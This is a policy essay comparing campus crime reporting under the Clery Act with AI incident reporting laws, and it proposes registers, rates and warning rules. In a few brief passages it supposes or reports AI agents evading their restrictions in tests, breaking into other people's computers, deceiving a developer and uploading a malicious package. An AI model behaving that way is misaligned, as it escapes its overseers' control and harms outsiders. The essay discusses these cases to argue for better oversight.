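If the monitors miss the recruitment failure, the developer has to hear about it from someone else. A rejected applicant gets a form letter. She may not know that software assessed her, and she almost certainly doesn't know which company trained the model. If she complains, she writes to the employer. The employer bought the software from a deployer, which rents the model from the developer. At each step, someone can reasonably treat a single complaint as one applicant's disappointment rather than a sign of a wider failure.

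Complaints can also go to the wrong team inside a company. At Microsoft, staff reassigned 14.3% of the AI incidents that people reported, compared with 9.3% of those that automated monitors detected. An alert often identifies the faulty service, whereas a customer may only be able to describe what went wrong on her screen.

An outside researcher might do better by sending the software pairs of invented applications that differ only in the applicant's name and counting the rejections. She would then need somewhere to report what she found. Sidhu and colleagues reviewed the published safety frameworks of 11 AI developers and found that six clearly described a channel for reporting problems. The other five may have channels that their frameworks don't mention. Eight of the 11 clearly offered bug bounties (payments to outsiders who find flaws), but these mostly concern security, so a biased recruitment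 tool may not qualify.

Failing that, the incident could become known through the press. The OECD's incident monitor scans reputable news media, and the AI Incident Database accepts reports from the public. Both depend on someone outside the company noticing a harm and connecting it to AI.

### Evidence that only the company holds

The assaulted student knows that someone attacked her. She can tell the town police, a hospital or a reporter, and any of them can make a record the college can't delete. The rejected applicants have only their letters. An investigator would need the applications, the model's answers and the date of the update to show what happened to them, and the developer and the 40 businesses hold those records.

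Some AI incidents have no human victim. If an agent gets around its restrictions during an internal test and an engineer stops it, the only record may be in the company's logs. If an agent breaks into someone else's computer, the owner may notice the intrusion without learning that an AI model was responsible, or whose model it was. A man who loses his savings to a scam that uses a cloned voice can go to the police, but the police file will rarely show which company's model produced the voice.

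This makes poor record-keeping more damaging for AI than for campus crime. A college that loses its file on a burglary can still ask the police and the victim, but an AI company that deletes its logs, or never keeps any, can truthfully report that it knows of no incident. The missing Title IX records at ten universities suggest that this could happen even if no one intends to hide anything.

### An AI counterpart of the campus security authority

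A reporting law for AI could start by listing the jobs whose holders must report incidents. The obvious ones are security and safety staff, on-call engineers, model testers, complaint handlers, and managers who deal with deployers. Once any of them heard a credible allegation, the law would treat the company as knowing about it, just as a college is treated as knowing what a hall adviser has been told. The employee would report the allegation to a central office without first deciding whether the model was at fault. Companies should also have to publish the job titles, as colleges do, and train the people who hold them.

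The counsellor exemption should be narrow. A company might want to exempt its lawyers, but it could then send every awkward report to them first and never count it. The company can keep legal advice confidential and still count the incident it concerns.

Automated alerts are harder to fit into the Clery model, because colleges have nothing like them. If an alert triggers the company's duty to report only after an employee reads it, the company gains by leaving alerts unread. If every alert triggers that duty, false alarms will swamp the register and the company will have a reason to run fewer monitors. A reasonable compromise would be to require monitoring of the most dangerous uses, set a deadline for staff to review serious alerts, and treat the company as knowing about any they miss. The company would also publish the size of its backlog.

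The law should set a minimum period for keeping logs. Colleges must keep the records behind their annual security reports for seven years, according to the Clery Center. AI companies could keep the records behind their incident counts for as long, but seven years of every conversation would be an enormous store of private information. Removing names offers limited protection because, as Sidhu and colleagues point out, attackers can sometimes recover sensitive details from anonymised data. It would be safer to delete ordinary conversations fairly soon and preserve the relevant ones as soon as an alert or complaint arrives. Companies should keep logs of what agents did in outside systems for longer, since a victim may take months to discover a break-in.

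Early deletion is a problem in cases like the recruitment failure, because the conversations would be gone if nobody noticed the pattern for a year. Where the law lets them collect such data, the deployers could keep acceptance rates by group and model version, which would reveal the problem without preserving anyone's application.

Deployers would have to report incidents to the developer. Article 26 of the EU AI Act already requires deployers of high-risk systems to inform the provider of a serious incident immediately. In the recruitment example, though, the provider is the business that sells the software, so the law would need to require deployers to inform the developer of the underlying model too. The developer could also ask all its deployers for incidents once a year, much as colleges ask the police. Its entry in the register should then state how many didn't answer, so that readers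 don't assume those deployers had no incidents. Unlike a college dealing with the police, a developer can write the duty to report into its contracts and cut off customers who ignore it.

The public also needs a way to report incidents. The California portal that takes developers' reports under SB 53 also accepts confidential reports from members of the public, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. That is a useful start, but the portal covers only critical safety incidents, and the recruitment failure isn't one. Ordinary members of the public will also rarely know that someone has stolen a model's weights or that a model has deceived its developer. The developer's employees are the most likely to know, so this part of the channel depends on whistleblower protections.

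A channel for everyday harms should accept a report as vague as a job applicant's "I think a computer turned me down". The office running the channel could then ask the employer which software it used, and ask the seller which model the software runs on. Requiring employers to tell applicants when AI has assessed them would also help, since people can't report an AI incident if they don't know AI was involved.

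## What the public sees: logs, yearly tables and rates

Once a college records a crime, the public may be able to see it in three places: a daily log, a yearly table and a federal website. Under the AI laws, incident reports go to officials, and the public sees very little of them.

### The daily log

The Code of Federal Regulations requires each entry in a college's crime log to give the nature, date, time and general location of the crime, and the outcome of the complaint if known. The college must let visitors see the last 60 days of entries during business hours, and it has two business days to produce older entries.

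The University of Maryland Police Department (UMPD) puts its log online. UMPD's *September 2026 Incident Log* (2026) shows that on 1 September 2026, officers arrested a drunk driver on Adelphi Road at 2:48 a.m. and took a report of a theft on Paint Branch Drive that they were still investigating.

That theft will probably never appear in Maryland's yearly Clery table, which includes thefts only if they are hate crimes. The log can be much fuller because it has to include every crime reported to the campus police. Lehigh, where Jeanne Clery was killed, also publishes a table under a Pennsylvania law, and that table counts ordinary theft. Lehigh University's *2026 Annual Security & Fire Safety Report* (2026) lists 66 offences in the table's main group for 2025, of which 41 were thefts.

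The log needs to include only crimes reported to the campus police or security department. If a student reports a rape to a hall adviser, it belongs in the yearly table but may never appear in the log. Maryland publishes a second log for such reports. UMPD's *July 2026 Campus Security Authority Incident Logs* (2026) list a case of fondling and one of dating violence, both reported on 9 July 2026 and dated to the previous October. The only other details given are that each happened in a residence hall and that the reports were confidential, so a public entry can evidently protect the person who made the report.

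Colleges can withhold details from the log to protect a victim's confidentiality or because another law forbids disclosure. They can also withhold details temporarily if there is clear and convincing evidence that releasing them would endanger someone, harm a criminal investigation, help a suspect escape or lead to the destruction of evidence, but they must publish the details once that danger has passed. The same rule would work well for AI. If an agent broke into a hospital's computers through an unknown software flaw, the developer could log the break-in immediately and describe the flaw after the hospital had fixed it.

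### The yearly table and the federal website

The yearly table is simpler. These rows come from Dominican University New York's *Campus Safety and Security Survey 2026* (2026):

| Offence | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rape, on campus | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Rape, in on-campus student housing | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The second row is part of the first, so the college received three reports for 2025, all about incidents in student housing. Lehigh University's *2025 Annual Security & Annual Fire Safety Report* (2025) includes a note about this overlap. The table doesn't show the building, whether the same man was accused more than once, or what the college did next. But it does name the college, so an applicant can compare it with another college's table.

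According to the Clery Center's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) from Student Journalists*, colleges must tell current students and staff when the annual report comes out and make it available to prospective students and staff. The federal website collects all the tables. Visitors can look up one college, compare up to four, chart national trends or download the whole data set, as described in the U.S. Department of Education's *Campus Safety and Security (CSS) Data Analysis Cutting Tool User Guide* (2017). The comparison page can show crimes per 1,000 students as well as totals.

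The website also gives some information about the quality of the figures. Each campus's page shows whether its numbers include crimes reported to the local police, which the college's own report may not mention. A college that changes a figure from an earlier year has to explain why, as the form in Word of Life's *2025 Campus Safety and Security Survey* (2025) shows. However, the Department doesn't add later corrections to its downloadable yearly files, so an old file may contain figures that a college has since corrected.

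### What the AI laws make public

According to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal research site, California's SB 53 requires the incident reporting form to cover the date of the incident, why it qualifies as a safety incident, a short plain description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The list doesn't include the model's name or the number of people harmed.

The law exempts these reports from California's public records act, so a journalist can't obtain them through a records request. From January 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly summary for the legislature and the governor that combines and anonymises the incidents it has reviewed. The summary must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or national security. CalMatters, a California news site, pointed out that readers won't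 learn which models were involved.

To keep its promise of anonymity, the office may have to publish a summary with little more than a total. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so even a brief description of an incident could reveal which one was responsible. If a college withholds log details to protect an investigation or someone's safety, Clery requires the college to release them once the risk has passed. California sets no date for releasing what it withholds.

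The European Union also keeps incident reports within government. The AI Act requires the authorities that receive the reports to protect confidential business information, and it doesn't require them to publish the reports. It provides for a public database of high-risk AI systems, but the database describes the systems rather than their incidents.

New York and Illinois make large developers publish their safety frameworks, but neither state appears to require a public list of incidents that names the companies. CalMatters reported in late 2025 that New York would rewrite its law to largely match California's, so New York's incident reports may be confidential, as California's are. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the New York law, she said a new state office would issue annual reports.

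No authority appears to have published the incident reports it has received under any of these laws. Most have had little chance to, because California's first summary isn't due until 2027, the New York and Illinois laws haven't taken effect, and Article 73 has had little to apply to. The European AI Office could have received reports under Article 55 since August 2025, but it doesn't seem to have released any. Outside these laws, the UK's AI Security Institute described incidents from its own tests, and American regulators publish crash reports from automated cars.

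The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August 2026 and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. CalMatters cites a Stanford group's finding that only three of 13 AI companies regularly reported incidents.

### The case for keeping reports confidential

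Secrecy can also improve safety. A pilot who nearly lands on the wrong runway may be the only person who knows how close she came. If she expects to see the mistake in a newspaper, or to lose her licence over it, she has good reason not to report it, and the next pilot may make the same mistake.

American aviation has a reporting system designed for this problem, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). Pilots, air traffic controllers and others can send reports to NASA, which runs the system for the airline regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA removes the names, and the FAA can't use the reports to punish people, with certain exceptions. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975.

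Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, looked at how incident reporting works in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They describe each system along seven dimensions. The Clery Act wasn't among their cases, but it fits the same scheme:

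| Dimension | Clery Act | ASRS | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Accountability | Learning | Mainly accountability |
| Who reports to whom | Colleges to the public and the Department of Education | Aviation workers to NASA | Frontier developers and the public to a state office |
| Kind of incident | Crimes | Safety problems | Safety and security incidents |
| How far the danger got | Harm and attempts | Near misses and hazards | Mostly actual harm |
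| Is reporting compulsory? | Yes | No | Yes, for developers |
| Who learns the reporter's name | Everyone knows the college | NASA, which then removes it | State officials |
| What happens next | Public figures; penalties for bad reporting | Warnings about hazards | State review; anonymised yearly summary |

Wei and Heim found that reporting systems rarely combine learning with accountability, because the two goals usually call for opposite designs. Fines and publicity hold people accountable but also discourage voluntary reporting. In one survey Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from use in court. The survey measured stated intentions rather than behavior, but the result is plausible.

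Near misses matter because they are much more common than serious incidents. In one hospital study, 82% of the reported safety incidents did no harm and less than 1% did major harm. A register limited to major harm would have left out more than 99% of the incidents the hospital could have learned from. If AI incidents follow a similar pattern, a developer might see dozens of agents try to get around their restrictions before one succeeds.

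But confidentiality doesn't guarantee that people will report. The Federal Railroad Administration copied the aviation system and also had NASA run its version, yet only 23 of about 800 American railway companies took part. Some later withdrew because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model would transfer easily to AI, where developers compete fiercely and are reluctant to share technical details. Unions help run some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes, but the AI industry has almost no unions.

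The aviation system also mainly protects individuals. A pilot can report her own mistake in confidence, but her airline must still report certain accidents and collisions to the FAA. The system is therefore a much better precedent for protecting an engineer who reports a colleague's error than for hiding a company's name after its product has injured someone.

### A public channel and a confidential one

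Publicity discourages some reports and secrecy hides others, so the obvious answer is to have two channels. In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, Dixon and Frase (2024) recommended combining mandatory reports from companies with voluntary reports and reports from the public. They drew on healthcare, where relying on voluntary reports had left incidents out and produced data that nobody could compare. Wei and Heim similarly suggest running separate systems for learning and accountability.

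Several industries already combine compulsory reporting with other reporting channels. Hospitals must report severe incidents to state agencies, while other channels collect near misses. The FAA has at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of aviation workers, alongside its compulsory accident reports.

These proposals don't necessarily make the compulsory reports public. Dixon and Frase propose that companies report to an independent body, usually a government agency, and Wei and Heim found that compulsory systems for companies are sometimes open and sometimes confidential. The Clery Act fills this gap by making serious cases public under the institution's name.

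For AI, the public channel could cover deaths, injuries needing hospital treatment and unauthorised entry into other people's computers. Near misses, such as an agent's failed attempt to enter a hospital's network, would go to the confidential channel. This is less strict than Clery, which makes colleges count attempted crimes. The difference seems justified because a victim or witness can often report an attempted burglary, whereas the developer may be the only one who knows that its agent tried to break in.

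Two rules would keep companies from using the confidential channel to hide incidents. A confidential report shouldn't excuse a company from reporting the same event publicly if it qualifies. The body that runs the channel should also publish how many near misses it receives, by type, without naming the companies. That body should not be the regulator, since NASA's lack of power over airlines helped people trust ASRS. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal standards agency, could be a reasonable choice, and bills in Congress have proposed a voluntary AI reporting system there.

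More channels can also mean more paperwork. In cybersecurity, 22 American federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which duplicate each other. A single form that sends each report to the right place would avoid much of this paperwork. The US Coast Guard already takes reports of oil spills and railway accidents and passes them to the responsible agencies.

### Why a count needs a rate

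Even a complete public table could mislead readers if it gave only counts. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain that the number of reported incidents depends on how often a given amount of use causes harm, how much use there is, and how likely someone is to notice and report the harm. Dividing the count by the amount of use, called exposure, gives a rate.

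Consider two invented companies that report on a year of chatbot conversations:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported incidents | 12 | 3 |
| Conversations | 40 billion | 2 billion |
| Reported rate per billion | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Share of incidents detected | 60% | 10% |
| Actual incidents | 20 | 30 |
| Actual rate per billion | 0.5 | 15 |

B is 30 times as dangerous as A, but its reported rate is only five times A's because B misses nine out of ten of its incidents. The counts make A look four times as dangerous as B.

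The public would see only the first three rows, since nobody knows how many incidents a company has missed. If the detection shares were swapped, the published figures would be the same, but A's actual rate would be 3 per billion and B's 2.5, so A would be slightly worse.

Reported rates can also make a company look worse when it gets better at detecting incidents. If B detected 60% of its incidents instead of 10%, it would report 18 instead of 3, and its rate would rise from 1.5 to 9. A newspaper would probably report that B's incidents had increased sixfold, even though its product would be no more dangerous than before.

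### Why small counts can't rank companies

Chance has a large effect on small counts. Lehigh's Pennsylvania table shows 5 burglaries in 2023, 6 in 2024 and 7 in 2025. The burglary rate per 100,000 students and staff rose from 55.11 to 74.30, or about 35%, mostly because of two extra burglaries. Rapes stayed at two each year, but the rate fell slightly because the university had grown. Reporting these rates to two decimal places makes them look far more precise than they are.

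Most campuses have this problem. An example in the Department of Education's guide gives 36,248 criminal offences at 11,306 campuses in 2015, an average of about three per campus. The website's comparison page uses only the latest year, which makes chance differences harder to spot.

Serious AI incidents may be just as rare. Suppose B's long-run reported rate is twice A's, at 0.6 per billion conversations. With 2 billion conversations a year, B would report an average of 1.2 incidents a year. If incidents happen independently, the chance that B reports none in a given year is e⁻¹·², or about 30%, even though it is the more dangerous company.

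The figures in the table are also uncertain. At the standard 95% level, B's 3 incidents are compatible with a long-run rate of about 0.3 to 4.4 per billion, and A's 12 incidents with about 0.16 to 0.52. The ranges overlap even though B's reported rate is five times A's. Such figures could identify a company doing far worse than the rest, but they couldn't rank ten similar companies.

Combining several years would narrow the range. If B reported 3 incidents a year for three years, its range would be about 0.7 to 2.8. Clery's three-year tables make this easy for colleges, and the average stays relevant because campus buildings change slowly. AI companies replace their models every few months, so a three-year average could mostly describe products no longer in use.

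Counting near misses would give larger numbers and steadier rates, but the confidential channel needs to keep those reports anonymous. The body running the channel could publish rates for the whole industry and privately tell each company how it compares with the others. In the public table, it would be better to print the range beside each rate and not rank the companies.

### Measuring exposure for agents

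For cars, the obvious measure of exposure is miles driven. Abraham and colleagues had nothing as good for deepfakes (fake images, audio or video made with AI), so they used "stars" on GitHub, a site where people share software. Users star projects they like or want to find again, so stars measure interest in the software, not how many deepfakes people make with it. The paper gives no measure for AI agents.

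Incidents per conversation is a fairly good measure for chatbots but a bad one for agents, because the amount of work in a conversation varies so much. One user might ask for a recipe, while another has an agent work overnight on thousands of files. Tasks also vary in size, and a company could lower its rate per task by splitting each task into ten smaller ones.

Agent hours are easier to compare, but they make faster models look worse. If a new model does the same work in half the time and causes the same number of incidents, it has twice as many incidents per hour as the old one.

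A better measure is probably the number of actions an agent takes outside its own workspace, such as sending an email, making a payment or connecting to someone else's server. An agent is most likely to harm an outsider through these actions, and companies can count them from their logs. Since checking the weather is much less risky than moving money, companies should give separate totals for the main types of action. They could add agent hours, which are simpler to check, as a second measure.

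Some products need other measures. For the faulty recruitment software in the earlier example, the natural choice is the number of applications it assessed. Testing also needs its own figures, because readers would learn nothing useful about testing or everyday use if incidents from a few of the UK AI Security Institute's test runs were combined with those from billions of everyday conversations.

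The regulator should choose the register's measures, because each company would prefer the ones that made it look safest. Even college crime rates are calculated in two ways. The federal website divides crimes by the number of enrolled students, while Pennsylvania divides them by full-time equivalent students and employees.

Companies may object that usage figures are trade secrets. Microsoft withheld its incident counts from the study of its cloud services, and the California summary must leave trade secrets out. Rounded figures could address much of this concern. Company A could report "30 to 50 billion conversations", which would put its rate between 0.24 and 0.4 per billion. That range is narrower than the uncertainty caused by chance. Developers of open models often can't measure exposure, because they don't know how much people use the copies they download.

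### What the existing databases can supply

Several public databases already collect AI incidents, mostly from the news. According to Dixon and Frase, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository, a similar independent collection, rely on media reports that members of the public submit. The OECD's monitor searches news stories automatically. By October 2025, the AI Incident Database held 1,200 incidents, drawn from 5,300 reports.

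These databases have an advantage over any company's own figures because the company doesn't decide what goes in. They often name the companies involved and link to detailed accounts. They can also draw attention to new kinds of harm early. For deepfake incidents since 2021, the median delay between an event and its report in the AI Incident Database was one day.

Incident databases built from news reports are much less useful for measuring how common harm is. Abraham and colleagues compared the AI Incident Database with the crash reports that California requires from companies testing automated cars. The monthly figures were only weakly correlated (0.123, where 1 is a perfect correlation). News coverage depends on what editors find interesting, so minor collisions in car parks rarely make the news. If an AI agent breaks its restrictions during an internal test, the incident won't appear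 in these databases unless the company announces it or someone leaks it.

The entries are also hard to combine. Dixon and Frase found that the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC classify harm differently and record different details. Wei and Heim add that such databases often lack the technical information engineers would need to prevent a repeat, and that companies contribute little to them. They contrast this with a national database of dam incidents, which includes material from federal programmes, engineers and professional organisations.

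So an official register should link to the existing databases, but it shouldn't simply take them over. Readers could then notice when a newspaper describes an AI-related death that is missing from the company's entry, and ask why.

### The fields of a public AI entry

SB 53's four required items are too few for a public register. An entry needs to tell readers who was involved, what happened, how large the harm was and how the company found out. The faulty recruitment update could look like this, with invented details added to the earlier example:

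| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Entry number | 2027-014 |
| Dates | Began 3 March; discovered 20 May; corrected 21 May |
| Developer, model and version | Company name; hosted model, version 4.2 |
| Where the model was running | In deployers' products |
| Organisations affected | 40 businesses, listed by name |
| Type of incident | Discrimination |
| People harmed | About 3,000 applicants |
| Exposure | 400,000 applications assessed |
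| How the company found out | Complaint from an employer |
| Cause and correction | Faulty update, now reversed |
| Status | Confirmed; last corrected 2 July |
| Details withheld | None |

The exposure field shows that the software wrongly rejected about 0.75% of the applications it assessed. If the company had withheld anything, the last field would give the reason and the date when the company would reconsider, much as Clery requires colleges to release some withheld log details once the danger has passed.

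The most revealing field may be how the company learned of the incident. If nearly all of a company's entries began with an outside complaint, its own monitoring is probably weak, and a low incident rate is not reassuring. If Company B reported only 3 incidents, and customers or journalists discovered all of them, readers would have good reason to suspect there were more.

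## Warnings issued while a danger continues

Logs and yearly tables describe crimes that have already happened. When a danger is still present, the Clery Act requires a college to send a timely warning or an emergency notification, depending on the kind of danger.

### The two Clery alerts

Two lawyers who advise colleges, Courtheoux and Irwin (2019), in *Emergency Notifications and Timely Warnings*, compare the rules:

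| | Timely warning | Emergency notification |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A Clery crime, reported to a campus security authority or the local police, that the college considers a serious or continuing threat | A significant emergency or dangerous situation that immediately threatens health or safety |
| Place | Anywhere in Clery geography | The campus only |
| Timing | As soon as pertinent information is available | Immediately on confirmation |
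| Audience | All students and employees | Any part of the campus population at risk |
| Content | Facts that help prevent similar crimes, such as the date, time, place and type of crime | Enough for people to decide how to protect themselves |
| Reasons for holding back | Victims' names stay confidential; the college may weigh the risk to police work | Only if an alert would hamper efforts to help a victim or deal with the emergency |

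A series of burglaries calls for a timely warning, while a bomb threat or an outbreak of meningitis calls for an emergency notification. A useful warning about an armed robbery would include the time, the building, a description of the robber and the direction he ran, not just advice to be careful.

The exception that lets a college withhold an emergency alert is narrow. For example, if police have surrounded a gunman who thinks he has escaped, he could learn from an alert that he hasn't. Even then, Courtheoux and Irwin suggest that a carefully worded message may be better than silence.

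The Department of Education also considers whether an alert could have reached people in time. It found that Pennsylvania State University was too large to warn with paper notices posted in and around a few buildings. In 2015 it faulted Montgomery College for taking two days to warn of a sexual assault. The college argued that the campus was essentially closed on those days, but admitted that its security office had no authority to send warnings itself.

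### Ten weeks at Eastern Michigan, two hours at Virginia Tech

On 13 December 2006 a fellow student murdered Laura Dickinson in her residence hall room at Eastern Michigan University. Police investigated the death as a homicide, but university officials denied this. They did not tell the campus the truth until police arrested the killer on 23 February 2007, 72 days after the murder. The deadline for students to leave their classes and housing with a full refund had passed the day before.

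The Department of Education found serious violations of the Clery Act. The president, the vice president for student affairs and the campus police chief all lost their jobs. In 2008 the university agreed to pay a fine of about $357,000, then the largest on record for a university.

The rule's vague wording did little harm here, because ten weeks is clearly not timely. The problem was that students couldn't complain about a missing warning while officials were denying there was anything to warn them about.

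The Virginia Tech case was a much closer call. On 16 April 2007 a gunman shot two students in a residence hall. According to Campus Safety's *Duncan Reinstates Fine Against Va. Tech*, officials first thought the shooting was a domestic incident, and the university waited more than two hours before emailing the campus. By then the gunman was chaining the doors of another building, where he killed 30 more people, according to Fox News' *Education secretary reinstates Virginia Tech fine*.

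Virginia Tech's *University Statement on U.S. Department of Education finding* (2010) argued that the Department was judging the university by a standard adopted after the shootings. The argument has merit for emergency notifications, which Congress added in 2008 because of this attack. But the duty to give timely warnings was much older, and the Department based its finding on what officials knew that morning, which was that someone had shot two students and nobody knew who or where he was. The university also produced statistics suggesting that other colleges usually took more than two hours to send alerts. The Department rejected this comparison because it considered a warning timely if it lets people protect themselves, however long other colleges take.

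The Department's own officials then disagreed about whether the university had broken the law. The Department imposed a $55,000 fine, the most it could charge (Student Press Law Center, *Va. Tech fined $55K for Clery Act violations*, 2011). A year later, its chief administrative judge overturned the fine and ruled that the university had not broken the law (ASIS International, *Judge Overturns Fine Against Virginia Tech for Mass Notification Delay*, 2012). Five months after that, Education Secretary Arne Duncan restored half of the fine, reasoning that if the university had doubts about timing, it should have sent the warning before 9:26 a.m. (Higher Ed Dive). In February 2014, the university paid $27,500 for the late warning and $5,000 for misstating its warning policy (Campus Safety, *Virginia Tech Pays Fines from 2007 Mass Shooting*).

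No one can know how many lives an earlier warning would have saved. The Department's report, quoted in Campus Safety's *Dept. of Ed* (2010), said only that an earlier one "might have made a difference".

A fixed limit of 24 hours would have put Eastern Michigan in breach on the second day, without any dispute over what "timely" means. But Virginia Tech would have met that limit, because it sent its warning after just over two hours. A rule for AI therefore needs both a fixed limit and a duty to warn as soon as possible.

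It should also require a written record of any decision not to warn. Courtheoux and Irwin report that, except in the worst cases, a college can avoid a penalty by showing that it followed its policy when it considered whether to warn. Wesley College sent no warning after a sexual assault and could produce no evidence that it had gathered or assessed any information about the continuing threat, and the Department found it in violation.

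### Too many alerts

The usual objection to broad warning duties is that people stop reading the alerts. Courtheoux and Irwin make this point about colleges that send more alerts than the law requires. They offer no measurements, but the claim is plausible because people often mute phone apps that send too many notifications.

The University of Montana issued no timely warnings from 2009 through 2012, although the Department counted at least ten crimes that called for one. It did send campus alerts about overdue parking fines and abandoned bicycles, and sending fewer of these would have made room for warnings about crimes.

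Colleges must send a timely warning to everyone, whereas an AI developer could write only to the customers who used a faulty version of its model. It could not write to people who use a chatbot without an account, so it would have to put a notice for them in the product itself.

### AI deadlines

The AI laws set firmer deadlines than the Clery Act. Sidhu and colleagues list the deadlines for California and the European Union, and the New York deadline comes from The Paypers' November 2026 report.

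| Law | Event | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | An appropriate authority |
| RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | State authorities |
| Article 73 | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | The authority in the country concerned, or the European AI Office for some systems |
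| Article 73 | Death | 10 days | The same |
| Article 73 | Other serious incidents | 15 days | The same |

All these reports go to authorities and reach the people in danger only if someone passes them on. None of these deadlines applies to warning those people. A college that reported an armed robber to the Department of Education but told nobody on campus would violate the Clery Act.

California's 24-hour rule comes closest to a warning, because an authority that hears of an imminent danger may be able to step in. But the state keeps these reports confidential, so a hospital or a software company can't count on hearing about a threat in time.

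In the recruitment example, the faulty update rejected about 3,000 applicants between 3 March and 21 May, or about 38 a day. The developer corrected the update the day after discovering the fault. If it had instead left the update running for the 15 days that Article 73 allows for reporting most incidents, the software would have rejected about 570 more people before the developer had to notify any authority.

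### Who needs an AI warning

The people who could use a warning fall into several groups, and each needs to know something different.

Users can stop relying on the product or limit what it can do. Someone whose agent has been sending unauthorised emails could cut off its access to her accounts, check what it sent and tell the recipients. To do that, she needs to know which version misbehaved and when.

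Deployers can usually do more. The 40 recruitment businesses could go back to an earlier version of the model, hold any unsent rejection letters, and ask employers to review the applications already rejected. Deployers also know who their own customers are, which the developer often doesn't. They need to tell the rejected applicants too, even after the developer has fixed the fault, because those applicants may still be able to ask for a second decision.

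The owners of attacked systems need the most detail. If an agent has broken into a hospital's network, the hospital has to disconnect the affected machines, change passwords, save its records and search for anything the agent left behind. It can do this much faster if the developer shares the agent's logs. Other people may also be at risk. When one of Anthropic's models uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, anyone who had downloaded the package needed to remove it.

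Developers can't reach all these people directly, so warnings have to pass through the same chain as complaints, in the opposite direction. Software companies already pass on warnings this way. When PHP, a programming language that runs most of the world's websites, needed an urgent security update in October 2026, WordPress' *Critical PHP Security Release* (2026) alerted the owners of sites built with WordPress, which depends on PHP. An AI developer could require deployers, by contract, to pass on its warnings too. A post on the developer's own blog would be a poor substitute, much like Penn State's paper notices.

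Companies should also have to keep any promises they make about warnings. Occidental College had promised to warn students of threats off campus, which the Clery Act doesn't require. When it failed to follow that policy, the Department rejected the college's argument that it didn't have to do more than the law required.

### When a warning helps attackers

A warning about a robber rarely helps the robber, but a warning about an unfixed software flaw or a trick that gets an AI model to ignore its safeguards may tell attackers where to look.

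Software makers deal with this by agreeing on a disclosure date with whoever finds a flaw. The finder reports the flaw privately, and the maker prepares a fix before that date. The maker may share the fix early with companies that distribute the software, on condition that they keep it secret. Everyone then publishes at once, so users can protect themselves as soon as they learn of the danger.

The October 2026 PHP flaws severely strained this practice. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that a developer found the first signs of one flaw in 2024. Nobody knew a practical way to exploit it, and work on a fix stalled and restarted over many months. On 11 August 2026 a researcher at the security firm Calif reported that attackers could use the flaw to run their own code on other people's servers. The Foundation then made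 the fix its top priority and kept the flaw secret while working on it.

The patches came out on 21 October, 71 days after Calif's report. Eastern Michigan concealed Laura Dickinson's murder for almost exactly as long, but the silence about the software flaw was much easier to defend. Students who knew about the murder could have locked their doors or moved out, and telling them would not have made the killer more dangerous. Without a fix, website owners could do little except take their sites offline, and an early announcement would have prompted attackers to try to exploit the flaw.

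The secrecy broke down shortly before the planned release date. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that rumours spread on social media and Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack working. The Foundation brought the release forward by a day. Early on the new release date, Chainguard, a company that had received the fix in confidence, published it before the Foundation did, so attackers could study the fix while most users were still waiting for it.

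Chainguard's chief executive said that reports of attacks justified releasing the fix before the embargo ended. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, argued that those reports didn't withstand scrutiny. But Amazon found an attempted attack from 17 October, four days before the release, according to a statement quoted by Tsai (2026) in *PHP2Shell*. At least one attacker therefore seems to have known about the flaw already. That strengthens the case for warning people sooner, but it doesn't justify one distributor publishing the fix alone, which protected its own customers while putting everyone else at greater risk.

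Much less damage followed than many people had feared. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported that by 26 October one group's decoy systems had received more than 50,000 attack requests and a researcher had recorded 35 successful attacks on his own decoys, but that there were no known public reports of a successful attack on a real organisation. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asked whether the security industry had overreacted. The low toll doesn't settle that question, because the warning may have prevented attacks. Owners had taken hundreds of sites offline, and others had presumably installed the fix.

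Two other facts suggest that keeping a flaw secret now delays attackers less than it used to. OpenAI independently reported the cause of the PHP flaw on the same day as Calif, and the security company Wiz reported it less than two weeks later. If several defenders can find a flaw almost at once, attackers with similar AI tools may soon find it too. Fixes also reveal flaws. UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026) reports that attackers were using a WordPress flaw about 90 minutes after WordPress released an emergency patch in July 2026, an interval far shorter than California's 15 days.

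Developers of hosted AI models should seldom need to delay a warning for long, because they can correct the model for everyone at once and switch off a dangerous feature while they work on it. Attackers also can't download the old and new versions to compare them. But a trick that defeats one company's safeguards may also work on a competitor's model, so the developer should tell its competitors privately before publishing the method.

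Openly released models are more like PHP, because copies will stay in use after the developer has released a safer version. Greig reports that at least 758,000 internet addresses were running versions of PHP too old to receive the fix. Waiting to publish until every copy of an open model is safe would mean never publishing.

### Notice first, details after the fix

A rule for AI could handle this conflict by separating the notice that a danger exists from the details of how it works.

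Once a company confirmed a continuing danger, it would have to notify the people who could act on the warning as soon as possible and within 24 hours. The notice would name the product and version, describe the kind of harm, recommend what to do and give a time for the next update. It would leave out anything that would help someone repeat the attack. The company would immediately and privately give the full details to the owner of an attacked system.

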